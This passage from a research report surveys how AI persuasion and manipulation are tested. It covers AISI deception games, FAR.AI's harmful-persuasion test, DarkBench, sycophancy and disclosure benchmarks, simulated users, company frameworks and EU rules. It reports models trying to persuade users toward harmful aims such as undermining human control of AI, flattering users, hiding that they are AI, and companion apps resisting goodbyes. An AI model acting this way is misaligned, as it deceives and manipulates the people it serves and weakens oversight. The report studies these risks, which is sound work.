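The UK AI Security Institute has tested more people, nearly 100,000 according to Gausen. Most took part in the study of 707 political issues, and about 3,500 in the work on AI companionship. Another 16,000 played deception games in which they had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if they thought it was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting the information.

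That result concerns the ability to get people to reveal secrets, which persuasion trials usually don't test. A scammer or a spy may need a password more than a change of opinion. But players of a game expect to be deceived and lose little if they are, so people may guard real secrets better.

### Whether a model tries to persuade

Researchers can't ethically measure how well a chatbot succeeds at some kinds of persuasion, such as recruiting people into a terrorist group. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only whether models try. The test, from the research organisation FAR.AI, has 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions to clearly harmful ones such as encouragement to kidnap someone. Evaluators instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays a user who disagrees, and a third judges whether each message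 is an attempt to persuade. The test counts refusals separately from replies that neither refuse nor argue for the statement.

Early results varied widely. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o refused to persuade on 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, depending on the type of harm. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases.

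Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly all, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI.

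Gemini's score also depended on how long it was set to reason. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics at the brief setting and about 25% at the long one. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings. An evaluator who tested only one setting could have judged Gemini either fairly cautious or almost completely compliant.

An attempt rate doesn't show that anyone would be convinced, but it is still useful. A model that refuses can't persuade anyone, and an argument that fails with a hundred people may work on the next one. Evaluators can also compare companies fairly by giving every model the same statements. But the test can't detect a model that manipulates people without instructions, because evaluators tell every model what to argue for.

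### Manipulative design, flattery and disclosure

Other benchmarks test whether models manipulate users without being asked to. DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for chatbot versions of manipulative web design, such as hidden cancel buttons. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as a test of single replies that covers sneaking (for example, changing a text's meaning when asked only to summarize it), sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged. Testing single replies can't detect tactics that appear later in a conversation, such as the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

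Sycophancy tests are quick to run, but different tests can lead to different conclusions about a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports two. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the test records how often the model changes its own answer. Grok 4.20 did so 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. The second compares the model's replies to two users with opposite beliefs, for example about whether aliens exist. The replies differed substantially in 35% of pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. So the newer model got better at sticking to facts, but it still adapted its replies to users' beliefs about as often. Adapting replies in this way is closer to what makes users more certain of their views.

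RealityTest, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. This matters for fraud because the commercial models that Gressel and colleagues tested never disclosed that they were AI.

A good score on one such test does little to predict scores on the others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including negotiations and work as an agent. They ranked the models in each setting by how often each one manipulated, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between settings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. With only six models, the correlation between any two settings is imprecise, but if some models were much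 more manipulative than others in general, the average should have been higher.

The causes of manipulation also varied by task. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do in future, while task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent facts. A company that tests only one kind of task could therefore fix the wrong problem.

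### Do simulated users share human weaknesses?

Simulated users let evaluators run thousands of conversations overnight without putting anyone at risk. *CogManip* (2026) used this approach to test 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4. GPT-4o played the human and also judged the conversations, so if it fails to recognise a kind of manipulation, it may miss that kind in both roles.

The evidence on whether simulated users react like people can seem contradictory. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared human and AI judgements of whether an argument was persuasive. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If people and models each found half of the arguments persuasive, they would agree on 54% to 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and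 too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when they judged an exchange as observers than when they played the person in it, so a simulated user's resistance depends partly on how the evaluator writes its role.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on when simulations can stand in for people, cites work in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. The model's predictions correlated with the real average effects at about 0.85 to 0.94.

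These findings are compatible because averages are easier to predict than individuals. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size, since predictions that were all double the real effects would still correlate perfectly with them. Persuasion evaluators care a lot about the size of effects, and even more about the few people who would suffer most. A simulated user has no savings to lose and can't be lonely or tired, although it can write as if it were.

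The DeepMind study offers a rare direct comparison, because Akbulut and colleagues ran the policy conversations with both people and simulated users:

| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Instructed only to help the user decide | – | 1.9% |

Simulated users drew out more than twice as many manipulative tactics as real users, probably because they behaved differently in conversation. But explicit steering produced more tactics than non-explicit steering with both kinds of user, and by a similar ratio. This suggests that simulated users are good enough for comparing two versions of a model, at least on propensity to manipulate. They are a poor guide to how often people will encounter manipulation, and a worse guide to how often it works. Their weakness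 on emotional appeals is a particular problem because fraud and companionship are the areas where evaluators would most like to avoid using real people.

### What companies promise and report

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google would then have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before an internal body could approve a public release.

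Google also recommends protecting such a model's weights, the files that make up the model, against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself, so it doesn't recommend stronger security. That expectation fits a propaganda campaign better than a private conversation, which nobody else may ever see.

The definition gives no figure for a substantial change, so much depends on how Google interprets its tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs and behaviour. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

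Kowal and colleagues object that the trial was too small to show this. They point out that Gemini 3 Pro's estimated odds of making people change sides were more than double its predecessor's, but with very wide margins of error. They think Gemini 3 Pro was probably more persuasive. They are right about the sample size, because detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who change sides would take about 390 people per model, counting only those who start on the other side. But the imprecise estimate is only weak evidence that persuasiveness rose. Google should have reported how large an increase its trial could rule out.

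According to the same report, outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and rarely got an overtly harmful reply. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini's near-total compliance in the FAR.AI test, unless the wording of the prompts explains the difference. Kowal and colleagues found that leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime, yet many comply when asked to persuade someone else to commit it. Safety tests that use only direct requests will miss this compliance.

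xAI tests manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay. The model has to get another AI model to say a codeword, without using the word itself, within 15 turns and before the other model guesses it. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. A person could be hopeless at this game and still talk a stranger out of a pension. The opponent was also a version of Grok 3 Mini, so the result says nothing directly about how Grok affects people.

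OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, and OpenAI said it would handle the risk through other measures, including investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but set no threshold, because Anthropic thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

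### European rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025 and apply only where the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

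The harm requirement makes compliance hard to test because experiments can ethically cause only small harms. A trial in which people lose 50 pence can show that a system gets them to act against their interests, but not that it is likely to cause anyone financial ruin.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies that sign it must assess and keep at an acceptable level in their most capable models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and xAI has signed the part on safety. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess a risk for which their own frameworks had no threshold in 2025.

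The code describes the risk mainly in terms of large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers elections and AI influence over regulators quite well, but it fits less well when a companion app harms lonely users one at a time. Article 5 could still apply there if the harm is significant.

### Which weaknesses the tests cover

The table lists some of the best available tests alongside the weaknesses they are relevant to. "No" means none of the tests in that row did so.

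| Weakness | Tests | Human participants | Real behaviour | Follow-up after a week or more | Vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues); RealityTest | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judgement shortcuts | Hidden objectives (Sabour and colleagues); false urgency (Akbulut and colleagues); DarkBench | Yes | Small stakes | No | No |
| Claims people cannot check | Political conversations (Hackenburg and colleagues); attempts to persuade (Kowal and colleagues) | Yes | Petitions and small donations | Yes, for opinions | No |
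| Conformity and deference | Data analysts (Herdağdelen and colleagues) | Yes | Professional work on an invented case | No | No |
| Emotional pressure | Simulated romance scam (Gressel and colleagues); guilt and fear (Akbulut and colleagues) | Yes | Installing a harmless app | No | No |
| Attachment and habit | A month with a friendly AI (Kirk and colleagues); goodbyes (De Freitas and colleagues) | Yes | Time spent chatting | Yes, during a month of use | Only in records of real use |

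Every row of the table has at least one test with people, which would not have been true a few years ago. The column for vulnerable groups is the emptiest. None of the trials set out to recruit people who were bereaved, in debt, seriously ill or under 18, and Gressel and colleagues screened out people in distress. Records of real use include such people, but they can't show what would have happened without the AI.

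The follow-up cells are empty for perception, judgement shortcuts, deference and emotional pressure. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the people who moved their imaginary savings after talking to Gemini would still have preferred the same fund a week later. The only other empty cell is for real behaviour in response to a fake voice or video. The evidence in the filled cells under real behaviour is weak because the stakes were small or invented.

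### Why the gaps persist

Ethical constraints explain most of the missing evidence on vulnerable people. Researchers normally need participants' informed consent, but people who know exactly how someone will try to manipulate them are on their guard. The usual compromise is to hide part of the purpose, keep the stakes low and explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues took this approach with oversight from an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and they required participants to watch a video and pass a quiz about what had really happened. The Reddit experiment was run without consent, and critics objected to its method even though the researchers had avoided the most dangerous subjects.

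This compromise works less well with vulnerable people, since someone in a mental health crisis may not be able to consent. But if evaluations leave them out, developers release products to millions of vulnerable people without evidence about how the products affect them. Drug trials that excluded children and pregnant women created the same problem, and doctors had to guess at doses for these patients.

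If researchers debrief participants right away, they also can't measure whether a change in belief lasts, which Costello and colleagues measured in their conspiracy experiments. Waiting a week to debrief is acceptable only if the new belief can do no harm in the meantime.

Cost is a better excuse for universities than for large AI companies. At £10 per participant, payments for all nine DeepMind studies would have come to about £100,000. Designing the studies, building the software and checking thousands of conversations probably cost more than that, but the total is still small for a company that trains frontier models. Long trials and studies of rare groups are more expensive, because researchers have to keep participants from dropping out or find people who are hard to recruit.

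Release schedules are a more serious obstacle. A trial with a one-month follow-up can easily take three months from recruitment to analysis, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, but reassesses later versions only when their capabilities have grown enough to matter. But a model's tendency to attempt manipulation can change without growth in capability. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate of attempts rose and fell sharply between successive versions of Gemini Pro over one year.

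Evaluators could sensibly run quick propensity tests on every model version and slower trials on a separate schedule. The trial results would still be useful after a model is replaced, because human weaknesses change much more slowly than models do. If a trial showed that 40% of a change in people's financial choices lasted, evaluators could use that figure for the next model until they had a better estimate.

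### A follow-up for financial advice

The missing follow-up for judgement shortcuts would be fairly easy to add. Researchers could repeat the DeepMind finance study with two real funds, both cheap and reasonable for a small investor, so that being persuaded wouldn't harm participants. Participants would agree at the start that the researchers may withhold some details until a second session. As before, one group would read cards and the other would talk to a model with a hidden preference.

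A week later, without any reminder from the model, participants would divide £10 of real money between the funds and later receive whatever their investment was worth. The researchers would explain the deception as soon as participants had chosen. The main result would be the share of people who initially preferred one fund but put most of their money into the other.

In the original study, 65% of people changed sides after talking to the explicitly steered model, against 35% of those who read cards. If 40% of that difference lasted, roughly as it does with political opinions, the gap a week later would be 12 points. Detecting it would take about 260 people per group who started on the other side. Only 44% of participants started there in the original study, and perhaps a fifth would not return, so a new study would need to recruit about 750 per group. The £10 payments would cost less than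 £15,000.

### A safer version for attached users

Researchers can study vulnerable users of companion apps by randomly assigning some of them to a more protective version. They would recruit heavy users who say they want to cut down and who score high on a loneliness questionnaire. Half would keep the ordinary version, and half would get one that never resists a goodbye or claims to suffer when the user leaves. Nobody would face more pressure than they already do, which makes the trial much easier to justify than one that gives lonely people an app that pressures them to stay.

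After four weeks, the app's records would show how many people had cut their use by at least a quarter. If 20% did so with the ordinary version, a trial with about 290 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Researchers should also ask about loneliness and time spent with other people, in case the safer version leaves some users worse off. People in immediate danger should get help instead of a place in the trial, and an independent monitor should be able to stop the trial early.

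The trial would need a company's cooperation, and a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to volunteer. Regulators could request the trial, or the maker of a well-being app that already avoids these tactics could run the reverse comparison with users who have just switched from an app that uses them. That comparison would be weaker, because people who switch apps may have decided to change their habits anyway.
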